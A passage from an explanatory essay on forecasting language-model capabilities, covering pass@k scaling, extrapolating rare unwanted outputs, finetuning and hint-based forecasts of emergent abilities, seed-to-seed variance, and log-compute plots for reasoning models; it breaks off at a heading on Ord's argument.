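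The pattern depends on the selection of problems as well as on the model. The researchers suspect it is common partly because benchmark writers choose problems with a wide range of difficulty. The pattern can't last forever on a finite test. Once k is much larger than one divided by the lowest pass rate, only the hardest problem matters, and the average falls exponentially too. If some problems are impossible for the model, the average levels off instead.

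This suggests it is better to forecast success over many attempts by first estimating the spread of pass rates and then calculating the curve from it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with drawing a straight line through the first few points on log axes. The straight lines were often badly wrong, and some predicted success rates above 100%. One problem is that the points all come from the same attempts, so an unlucky sample shifts the whole line. Another is that the first points may come before the power law holds.

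Kazdan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier paper, also found that the paper's method of estimating the spread consistently predicted too little success over many attempts. Their replacement uses the number of successes and failures on each problem. It also makes more attempts on the hardest problems, which account for nearly all the uncertainty. Its forecasts for up to 1,000 attempts per problem were the closest to the true values, which the team measured with 10,000 attempts per problem. All of this assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from its failures.

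Compute and repeated attempts can go into the same formula. Krajewski and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, modelled the HumanEval success rate Q for a model with training compute C and k attempts:

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α·ln C + β·ln k + δ·ln C·ln k

Here α and β are negative, so more compute and more attempts both raise the success rate. The last term lets extra attempts help larger models more, as they did in the data. The team fitted the formula to smaller models with up to 32 attempts, and its mean absolute error on the other results was 2.8 percentage points. For single attempts, their simpler law had an error of 1.7 points on HumanEval. Both errors are measured in the success rate a user would see, but the team extrapolated much less far than OpenAI did.

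### The rarest outputs

Developers face a similar problem with unwanted outputs. A company may test a model on a few thousand requests, while its users send billions. If each request has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a certain bad output, that output will almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000 requests, but the chance that it appears at least once in 500,000 requests is above 99%.

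Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the small test to the large number of requests. They first estimate, for every test request, the probability that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. This is informative even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests n increases. If Q is the probability that only one request in n exceeds, their formula is

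−ln Q = a/n^c

The constants a and c come from the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula has the same form as the one OpenAI used for coding, with the number of requests in place of compute. It is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

Suppose that one request in 100 has a probability above 0.001%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01%. If Q is this threshold, −ln Q has fallen by a fifth, from 11.5 to 9.2. If it falls by another fifth each time the number of requests grows tenfold, one request in 10,000 should have a probability above about 0.06%, and one in 100,000 should have a probability above about 0.3%.

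Jones and colleagues tried this on several Anthropic models, forecasting up to three orders of magnitude beyond the number of requests tested. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the tests involving dangerous information. Across a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 requests, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error across those settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off.

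The direction of the errors matters more in safety forecasts than in most others, because an estimate that is too low gives false reassurance. The method's estimates were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test requests. The simpler method's fit depended mostly on typical requests, which give little information about extreme ones.

A forecast that is off by a factor of ten may be good enough to show which risks need more testing, but that is a large error for a company deciding whether to release a model. The forecasts also depend heavily on which few requests happen to rank highest in the test. They assume that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers did, but people who want a harmful answer will change their approach when one fails. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of requests, but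 they have not tested it anywhere near that scale. The method also doesn't predict what a larger model will do, because it starts from measurements of an existing model.

Sampling enough answers to measure a tiny probability takes a lot of computation, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out, so in most of the experiments the team instead calculated the probability of one fixed text. A model can express the same harmful content in many other ways, so this can greatly underestimate the chance of a harmful answer. In a smaller experiment that did sample full answers, the forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. *Estimating Tail Risks* offers a way to estimate the chance of any harmful answer with less computation, by steering a model towards such answers and correcting for the steering. *Training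 Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues to agents other than language models, and trains the agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast.

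## Forecasting a test on which small models score zero

Suppose a developer can afford four small models, and all four score zero on a test. On a linear axis the scores form a flat line, and extending that line gives a forecast of zero for a model of any size. Scores of zero can't be plotted on a log or logit axis. Repeated attempts, which researchers have used on coding problems, might reveal a success rate of one in 10,000, but a rate of one in a billion would take far too many attempts to measure.

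A forecaster can instead change the task until small models begin to succeed, measure how their scores respond to the change, and extrapolate back to the original task. Researchers have done this by training models on the task beforehand and by giving them hints.

### Training small models on the task

Finetuning is a short round of extra training on examples of one task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used it to forecast where a flat accuracy curve would start to rise.

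They worked with OpenLLaMA, a series of openly available models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and with snapshots saved during training. They plotted accuracy against per-token loss instead of compute, because snapshots with the same loss had similar accuracy whatever their size. Without finetuning, accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K stayed flat until the loss fell to a certain value, and then rose. After finetuning, the rise began at a higher loss, so weaker models already showed it. Finetuning on more examples moved the starting point further towards weak models. The researchers described the curve with a flat line and a slope:

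accuracy = B + A·max(E − loss, 0)

Here B is the score on the flat part, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. E depends on n, the number of finetuning examples:

E(n) = k·(log n)^a + c

They estimated all the constants together, then set n to the small number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the forecast for models without finetuning.

The team fitted the forecast using only snapshots of the smallest model, then checked it against the two larger models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true one. The team then removed the strongest snapshots from the fit to see how early the forecast would have worked. On MMLU, the first model to beat guessing used 4.3 times as much compute as the strongest snapshot the forecast needed. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (which tests whether a model can judge if sentences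 are grammatical), and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

These leads are short compared with OpenAI's 1,000-fold extrapolation for GPT-4, although OpenAI had some successes on every problem to extrapolate from. The tolerance of 0.1 is also fairly generous. Under the scaling law that Snell and colleagues used for Meta's Llama 2 models, reducing the loss of a 70-billion-parameter model by 0.15 requires increasing its size to about 325 billion parameters. The main experiments used smaller models, which improve faster with scale, so 0.1 corresponded to a smaller increase in scale there, but it may still equal a good part of a fourfold lead.

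Snell and colleagues made one forecast about an ability that no model in the Llama 2 family had. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. After finetuning the three available sizes, the team forecast that Llama 2 models would begin to solve APPS problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta released no Llama 2 model of that size, so the forecast remains untested. The team also doesn't know why finetuning shifts the curve. It may bring out something the model has already learned or speed up a change that more scale would have brought.

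### Three ways of giving a hint

Van Adrichem and colleagues mostly make the questions easier rather than change the models. They tested this most thoroughly on Delphi, a series of models that the Marin team trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest has 25 billion parameters. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one of these models, the team forecast the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. Accuracy was much less useful for forecasting, because below about 10²¹ FLOP it stays near chance even while the probabilities of the right answers improve smoothly. On GSM8K, every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP scores between 0.5% and 2%, and the 10²³ FLOP model scores 25.9%.

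One way of hinting, truncation, puts the beginning of a worked solution in the prompt. The hint level H is the fraction of the solution shown. Another, masking, hides randomly chosen words throughout the solution, and H is the fraction of words left visible. In both cases the researchers removed the final answer so that a model could not copy it.

Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token as the small model writes. The "logits" here are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities, not the log odds of solving a problem. The method adds H times the teacher's scores to the small model's own. Leaving aside a sampling setting that sharpens the result, each token's new probability is proportional to

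p(small model) · p(teacher)^H

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the small model assigns the right one a probability of 10% while the teacher assigns it 90%. The mixture assigns it 10% at H = 0, 25% at H = 0.5, 50% at H = 1 and 90% at H = 2. The log odds rise linearly with H, so the probability follows a logistic curve. For GSM8K, the teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with the full solution in its prompt.

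Accuracy rose smoothly with H under all three methods. With half the words of the solution visible, every Delphi model of 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP or more scored above 7%. Truncation made little difference until the prompt contained most of the solution.

### Trading hints for compute

The researchers then fitted one formula, a floored sigmoid, to every combination of model and hint level:

accuracy = max(F, b + (a − b)·σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃))

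C is training compute and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic curve. a and b are the curve's upper and lower limits, and F is a floor that keeps accuracy flat until the curve rises above it. Compute and hints affect the curve only through a weighted sum of log₁₀ C and H, so raising H by 1 has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂/β₁).

An invented example shows how this produces a forecast. In it, β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 8, the limits are 0 and 100%, and there is no floor.

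| Training compute | H = 0 | H = 0.25 | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 | H = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 27% |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 0.09% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 27% | 73% |

On a test of a few hundred questions, both models would probably score zero without a hint. With hints, the larger model, trained with ten times the compute, scores the same as the smaller one does when H, the fraction of the solution shown, is 0.25 higher. If each further tenfold increase in compute also matches a 0.25 increase in H, a thousandfold increase matches 0.75. A model trained with 10²³ FLOP should then score 27% without a hint, as the 10²⁰ FLOP model does when H is 0.75.

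The real curves followed the formula fairly closely. With six constants per family, the formula's average error was 3.1 percentage points for masking, 3.3 for truncation and 1.7 for logit mixing. Fitting a separate curve to each model and each hint level took dozens of constants and only reduced the error to 1.8 points for masking and 1.6 for truncation.

### The Delphi forecast

With logit mixing, the formula forecast the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 points, using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. Adding models with up to 10²² FLOP reduced that error only to 12 points.

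The ordinary sigmoid can also forecast too high a score. It did so when fitted to only the three smallest models, which had at least 5,600 times less compute than the largest. Several scores near zero hardly constrain a sigmoid, so a little noise can make its forecast too high or too low. The worst error was on AIME, an American mathematics competition, where a sigmoid fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models forecast nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The hinted forecast from the same two models was off by 3 points.

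Across Delphi and four other model families, on GSM8K, AIME and the very hard academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), hinting cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The 21 points are partly due to a weak baseline. On Qwen2.5, the sigmoid was off by 88 points, while always predicting zero would have been off by 12. The two-stage method that Meta used for Llama 3 is a stronger baseline, but it also did badly on Delphi, with errors of 16 to 24 points, because its conversion from loss to accuracy has to be fitted to the same near-zero scores. Marin avoids this problem by fitting the conversion to other developers' stronger models, but a developer training the strongest model in the world has no such models to use.

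The good Delphi result also depended on repeated training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies of the smaller models from different random starting points and averaged their scores. Across nine choices of which models to fit, the error averaged 3.3 points with these copies and 10.2 points with only the original run at each budget. Small models take little compute to train, so the extra runs are manageable, but a forecaster who skipped them could be badly misled.

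Unlike Marin's forecast of the loss, none of this was registered in advance. The largest Delphi model already existed, and the researchers chose the floored sigmoid after looking at hinted scores for whole families, including the largest models. The exact 3-point figure is also based on a single model trained once.

### When hints mislead

Hints that raise scores above zero are useful for forecasting only if they separate models that all score zero without them. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered a test in which the program submits the correct answer with probability H and otherwise lets the model try. Accuracy is then H + (1 − H) times the unhinted accuracy. Every model that scores zero without hints therefore scores H with them, so the hinted scores don't show which model is closer to succeeding. The researchers proved that hints can't improve any forecast if the hinted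 score depends only on H and the unhinted score.

Even hints that separate the models may not have the same effect as extra compute. On Delphi, forecasts from masking alone were much too low beyond a tenfold extrapolation, and forecasts from truncation alone were much too high. Their average did well because the errors partly cancelled, which may not happen on another test. Models below 10²² FLOP scored at most 12% under truncation even with the whole solution in the prompt, so they could make little use of it.

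Logit mixing went wrong on Qwen2.5, where smaller models outscored larger ones at intermediate hint levels. Small models make less confident next-token predictions, so the teacher's scores override them more easily. When the teacher and the model favored different tokens at H = 1, the teacher's token ranked first after mixing 51% of the time for the half-billion-parameter model and 37% for the 7-billion-parameter one, so the same value of H gave the weaker model a bigger hint. Adjusting the teacher's scores to each model's scale largely fixed the problem, but the team devised this correction after seeing the failure and tried it only on AIME.

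*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures help in bits, using the model's own predictions. The model generates multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each possible reply, then a guide that has access to the target picks one. A reply with probability p counts as −log₂ p bits of help, so a reply with probability 1/2 counts as 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 counts as 3. If the model reaches the target with K bits of help on average, its chance of reaching it alone is at least 2^(−K), because it could have picked the same replies by sampling from its own probabilities.

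Wen and colleagues had five models reconstruct the central ideas of 87 recent machine-learning papers. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits, which guarantees an unaided chance of at least about one in 10²¹, a rate too low to measure by repeated attempts. The real chance may be far higher, since this lower bound excludes other routes to the same idea. Wen and colleagues compare existing models and don't forecast larger ones, but van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that a budget of bits could serve as the hint level in their formula.

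### Starting an agent partway through

Hints also make it possible to compare existing models that nearly always fail using fewer attempts. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven models that all scored below 1% on AIME. One hinted attempt per problem gave about as good a ranking as five unhinted attempts.

Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to coding agents in *Before They Can Solve*. A base model, which has had only the initial stage of training, can rarely repair a large program from start to finish because it cannot reliably operate the tools. The team replayed successful repairs by stronger agents and ran the program's tests after every change to find the step at which the tests first passed. They then started ten base models just before that step and gave each 16 attempts to finish the repair.

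The resulting ranking almost matched the finished models' ranking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, with a rank correlation of 0.988. The base models' scores on HumanEval's short programming tasks correlated at −0.39 with the same results. However, Yu and colleagues predicted the order of ten models, not the scores of larger ones. A model that can take the decisive step may also be unable to reach that step on its own.

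### Dangerous abilities that no model has

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends that tests for dangerous abilities register gradual improvement, for example by counting milestones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts the steps a model completes in a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers models released up to February 2026, the newest models completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average and never more than three, so they would all have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

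The step count showed that models had begun the attack, but it gave little information about the steps they had not reached. Starting a model partway through the attack, as Yu and colleagues did with software repairs, would have tested those steps directly. Van Adrichem and colleagues propose giving agents this kind of hint but have not tried it on safety tests.

These hints all require a person or model that can already do the task. For AIME and HLE, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 wrote most or all of the reference solutions, and the researchers dropped HLE questions for which they could not obtain a correct one. On those tests, hinting therefore forecast abilities that stronger models already had. The GSM8K solutions came with the benchmark, so masking and truncation needed no stronger model there. Solutions from human experts could similarly help forecast a dangerous ability that no model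 has, such as carrying out a difficult kind of cyberattack, although writing down a detailed solution might itself be dangerous.

There is also little evidence about false alarms. The main results leave out families in which every model scores zero, because the researchers consider those forecasts trivial. But a safety team that has seen only zeros doesn't yet know whether the next model will score zero too, so it needs that forecast. The omitted cases, which the paper charts in an appendix, include Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 on HLE, where scores stay between about 2% and 4% at every size. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small models that could not acquire the ability in question, to count how often a forecast wrongly predicted it. A similar trial of hinted forecasts would show how far a safety team should trust one, whether it predicts a dangerous ability or predicts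 none.

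## Sudden gains that remain under continuous metrics

The forecasting methods described so far all look for something that improves steadily while the score of interest is still flat, such as the loss on the answer, a tiny pass rate or accuracy with hints. If an ability appears all at once, there may be no such signal. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in 2023 that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump, but they left open whether every jump arises this way. Several later experiments have found jumps that remain when the metric changes, mostly in models far smaller than any commercial chatbot.

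### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss, the per-token loss on the training text. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested snapshots saved during training. Snapshots with the same loss had about the same scores, regardless of model size. On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed.

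Du and colleagues then re-scored the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability models gave the correct option also began to rise only once the loss was below about 2.2. The Brier score was already falling before that point, but it was no better than 0.75, the score of a model that always gives each of the four options a 25% probability.

A Brier score can improve a lot without reaching that level. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it isn't, for an average of 1.5. If it learns to spread its probability evenly, its score halves to 0.75, although it is no better at picking out the correct answer. Du and colleagues suspect that something similar explains the smooth Brier curves for LaMDA in the 2023 paper. They had to guess how that paper had scaled the score, but by their reading, only the largest LaMDA model did better than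 an even spread.

A model may still be learning while its score stays at chance. Wu and Lo found that gains on some MMLU questions can cancel losses on others, and the two continuous metrics used by Du and colleagues could hide gains in the same way because they are averages over a whole test. Both metrics also ignore everything except the listed options. Du and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which the full probability of the correct answer rose smoothly on almost every BIG-Bench task. They reply that the wrong answers were becoming more probable too, so the models weren't getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That reply is fair if the question is whether the models had the ability, but a forecaster may still find the smooth curve useful as an early sign.

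A threshold on a plot against loss shows how well a model must predict text before an ability appears, rather than how much compute a developer must use. Models trained with the same compute can reach different losses. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, for example, beat the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU with less compute.

 

A scaling law can convert a loss threshold into a compute threshold, but only after some model has crossed it. Above a loss of 2.2, the curves are flat and don't show where the rise will start. The rise itself was gradual, and it would also look gradual plotted against compute. If loss falls as C^(−0.05), as in Kaplan's compute law, going from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about 2.5 times the compute. In the terms used earlier, this gain is hard to predict but not especially sharp.

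The evidence for the threshold comes from only three training runs. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, but none rose clearly above chance on these four benchmarks. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and their way of splitting it into tokens, so other developers can't use it directly.

### Hundreds of runs that differ only in the seed

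Most scaling plots show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues show that this can be misleading. They trained small models from scratch hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

In one task, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits had to add 40-digit numbers, which tested whether they had learned a method that works at any length. They wrote their answers backwards and had markers to help them line up the digits. The team varied model size by changing either the number of layers or the width of each layer, and trained 200 models at each size. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low.

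Suppose, for example, that 10% of seeds reach 90% accuracy at one model size and 60% do at the next, while the rest stay at 5%. The average accuracy rises from 13.5% to 56%, although no model scores close to either average. If a researcher trains only one model at each size, the scaling plot will show accuracy staying at 5%, staying at 90%, jumping from 5% to 90%, or falling from 90% to 5%.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Chance of this result | What the plot seems to show |
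|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 54% | A sudden jump |
| 5% | 5% | 36% | No progress |
| 90% | 90% | 6% | An ability that was already there |
| 90% | 5% | 4% | A collapse |

Scale changes the probability of success here, and that probability may follow a smooth curve. The odds of success rise from 1:9 to 3:2, a factor of 13.5. Another increase by the same factor would give odds of about 20:1, so about 95% of seeds would succeed at a third size. But making this forecast requires many runs. At a 10% success rate, a researcher would have to train 29 models to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

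The real results looked much like this. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the average score and the share of models above 20% accuracy mostly rose more gradually. On a second task, counting from one number to another, the team could pick out one seed whose scores jumped with size and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. Neither curve means much, because using the same seed at two sizes doesn't make the two models similar, so each point is a separate random draw.

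Exact match could have created the two clusters by itself, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer count as wrong. To check this, Zhao, Qin and colleagues took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged it over all answers. This score has no cutoff, so small changes in token losses can change it only slightly. They used the worst token because failing models still get most digits right, and averaging over all digits would have hidden the failures. Under this score, the addition models still formed two clusters, but on the counting task the failed models were more spread out and the split was less clear.

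One change was abrupt even across the whole population of models. No addition model succeeded below a certain size, but some were highly successful once models had three layers, or two attention heads (the components that set how much each earlier token contributes to a prediction) per layer. The researchers interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs still failed at that size, so someone training only one model per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

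The counting task also produced a curve in which average accuracy fell and then recovered as the models became wider. The average among successful models improved throughout, so the drop came only from a lower chance of success. Some reports that larger models do worse on a task could have the same cause, though nobody can tell from a single run at each size.

### Tests on language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao, Qin and colleagues took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They used 80 seeds for each mixture.

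When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored close to zero. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every model scored around chance or better. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached that level with every seed at 10%, so increasing model size had much the same effect as adding training examples. The losses on the answers also formed separate clusters, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they were a single group.

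This is a real split in an actual language model, but guessing would score 25%. The two clusters differ mainly in whether they had learned to reply with a valid option. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) also found that models learn question formats at different times. In one training run, the model became competent at completing factual sentences after 70,000 steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at negated multiple-choice questions after 868,000. But format probably doesn't explain the whole threshold that Du and colleagues found, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a multiple-choice format similar to MMLU's.

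Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, did not reset any layers. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. Ten complete training runs with different seeds are available at each size. In one task, the model sees a list of numbers followed by most of the same list again, and has to supply the last number. The answer is a single token, so requiring an exact match on a long answer can't cause a jump.

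The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of the run and then rose sharply between two consecutive snapshots, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing varied from seed to seed, but the rise came earlier on average in larger models. All ten seeds learned the list task at 160 million and 410 million parameters, while some of the smaller models never did.

The researchers plotted this probability on a linear axis, where a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% would be invisible, so the curves alone don't rule out earlier progress. In a second, more convincing experiment, they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the snapshot just after the jump into the one just before it, and left everything else unchanged. This recovered most of the later snapshot's performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls it an unsolved problem to tell which jumps reflect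 a real change in a model's mechanisms. The copying experiment does much to solve it for these few simple tasks.

### How a procedure can arrive all at once

The list task needs at least two attention heads. One identifies the token before each position, and the other uses this to find the matching place in the first list and copy what followed. Neither head helps much without the other, so the score barely improves until the model has both.

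Baherwani and colleagues also built an artificial task that shows this more clearly. The model reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A model that uses only two of the three bits does no better than chance, because the third can always reverse the answer. Accuracy, probability and loss all stay at chance level until the model uses all three. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and partial success gives almost no hint about which three are right.

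In training, the loss stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops, and each drop came when the model learned which inputs mattered for one of the outputs. Finding those inputs was clearly the hard part, because when the researchers biased the model's attention towards them, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once. With eight relevant bits instead of three, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps, but a model with this help learned the task in fewer than 1,000.

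Models can also split into groups that follow different rules. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model should move the main verb's "does" to the front, but one that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb will move "doesn't". On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, a model that follows the correct rule scores 100% and one that follows the other scores zero. Models with three layers scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. With six layers, most models scored 100% and some scored zero, depending on the random seed. The larger models therefore applied one rule more consistently, though for some it was the wrong rule.

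A model may make gradual internal progress while its score stays flat. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied small models on algorithmic tasks and found that attention moved gradually towards the right pattern before the loss suddenly dropped. A forecaster who could measure this movement would have a warning that test scores don't provide. But they would need to know the right pattern in advance, which is possible for an artificial task but not for ordinary language, because it has no single correct pattern.

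### Jumps during training and jumps across scale

Many of these results concern sudden changes during one training run, which are different from sudden differences between finished models of increasing size. For example, Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained only one size of model, with 3.6 million parameters, to write Shakespeare one character at a time. The loss fell smoothly throughout training, but across five seeds the text changed abruptly between the 230th and 250th passes through the training data. The average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed.

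The metric could still explain the jump that Hong and Hong report, although they argue that it can't because their measures are continuous. By default, the model always wrote its most probable character, and a tiny change in probability can alter which character that is. Their measures also depend on sorting every word as correct or incorrect. The loss has neither problem, and it showed no jump. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence than the clusters in worst-token loss. It also can't show what happens as models grow.

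The Pythia results suggest how the two kinds of jump are connected. If larger models tend to learn a skill earlier, the share of models that have it by the end of training will rise with size, even though each of those models learned it abruptly. Longer training would move that rise towards smaller models. If every model trains long enough to learn the skill, a plot of finished models will show no jump.

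The timing of a sudden change can also be fairly regular. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied when models develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Its formula for the number of training steps needed is

steps = e^13.5 · B^(−0.47) · T^(−0.59)

where B is the number of text sequences processed in each step and T is the length of each sequence in tokens. Doubling B cuts the number of steps by about 28%, and doubling T cuts it by about a third. The formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the runs it was fitted to. This is a good fit rather than a tested forecast, but it shows that a change can be sudden and still come at a fairly regular time.

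### One run, many runs or a whole benchmark

The strongest evidence is for jumps in a single training run on a single skill. The average over many runs usually changes more gradually, though it can also rise quickly when models first become large enough to learn the skill. A benchmark score also averages over questions, which may depend on many skills that a model learns at different times. Baherwani and colleagues found that even questions from the same task jumped at different times, so they followed one question at a time. They see their results as support for an earlier theory that the smooth fall in overall loss is the sum of many small, abrupt gains.

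To extend the invented example to a benchmark, suppose that a large model has a 60% chance of learning each of 1,000 unrelated skills, and scores 90% on questions for the skills it learns and 5% on the rest. Its overall score will typically be within one or two points of 56%, even from a single training run. With ten skills, the typical deviation is 13 points. If every question depends on one shared skill, such as replying in the required format, the model will score either 5% or 90% on the whole benchmark.

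Developers of the largest models are like the researcher with one run at each size, since they can rarely afford to train such a model twice. This matters fairly little for a broad benchmark, because averaging over its questions has much of the same effect as averaging over repeated runs. It matters much more for a specific ability that depends on one procedure, which is often what a safety team wants to forecast. Training the smaller models several times, as in the Delphi forecasts, makes it easier to estimate how often a run succeeds. But even a perfect forecast of the success rate would give the developer only a probability that the one large model will have the ability.

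How often this happens in large models is unknown. The main experiments with many seeds tested models with at most 1.5 billion parameters on arithmetic, grammar, copying and answer formats. None of these is difficult for today's largest models. Those models might learn harder skills, such as planning a long cyberattack, just as abruptly, or build them gradually from many smaller skills they already have. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

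## Reasoning models: accuracy against the logarithm of compute

Most of the disputes so far concern how to score answers, but OpenAI started one about the horizontal axis in September 2024 when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before giving its answer, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve o1's. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), plots o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against the compute used in training and, separately, against the compute used to work out each answer. In both plots, accuracy is on a linear axis and compute is on a log axis, and the points lie close to a rising straight line.

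With one attempt per problem, the finished o1 model solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 competition, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised o1's score to 83%, a gain of 9 points for 64 times the answering compute.

### What the straight line costs

A straight line on these axes has the formula

accuracy = a + b·log₁₀C

where C is compute and b is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase. OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes, so this invented example uses b = 10.

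| Compute | Accuracy | Extra compute for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | |
| 10 | 50% | 9 |
| 100 | 60% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 900 |

Going from 40% to 60% accuracy takes 100 times the compute. On a linear axis 10 centimetres wide, the first three points would fall within the leftmost centimetre, and the rise from 60% to 70% would fill the other nine. Each time compute doubles, the accuracy gained from one more unit of compute halves.

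In the earlier example of four models, success was proportional to compute, and a log compute axis made that steady gain look like a jump. Here the same axis makes shrinking gains look steady. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that readers can easily miss a log scale for costs because charts very rarely use one. The log axis suits readers who expect compute to keep multiplying, but a linear axis is more useful to anyone who has to pay for it.

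Which compute the axis measures also matters. The research organisation Epoch AI argues in *How far can reasoning models scale* that the training plot for o1 must show reinforcement learning compute alone. If it showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of the initial training (pretraining) missing. For example, if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the first tenfold increase raises total compute by only about 9%.

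| Reinforcement learning compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Total compared with previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

If accuracy follows the straight line, every row adds the same number of points. The first tenfold increase raises total compute by only 9%, while the last multiplies it by nine. If accuracy were plotted against the logarithm of total compute, the line would rise almost vertically and then become less steep. A forecaster who extended the early part would greatly overestimate later accuracy.

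### Ord's argument

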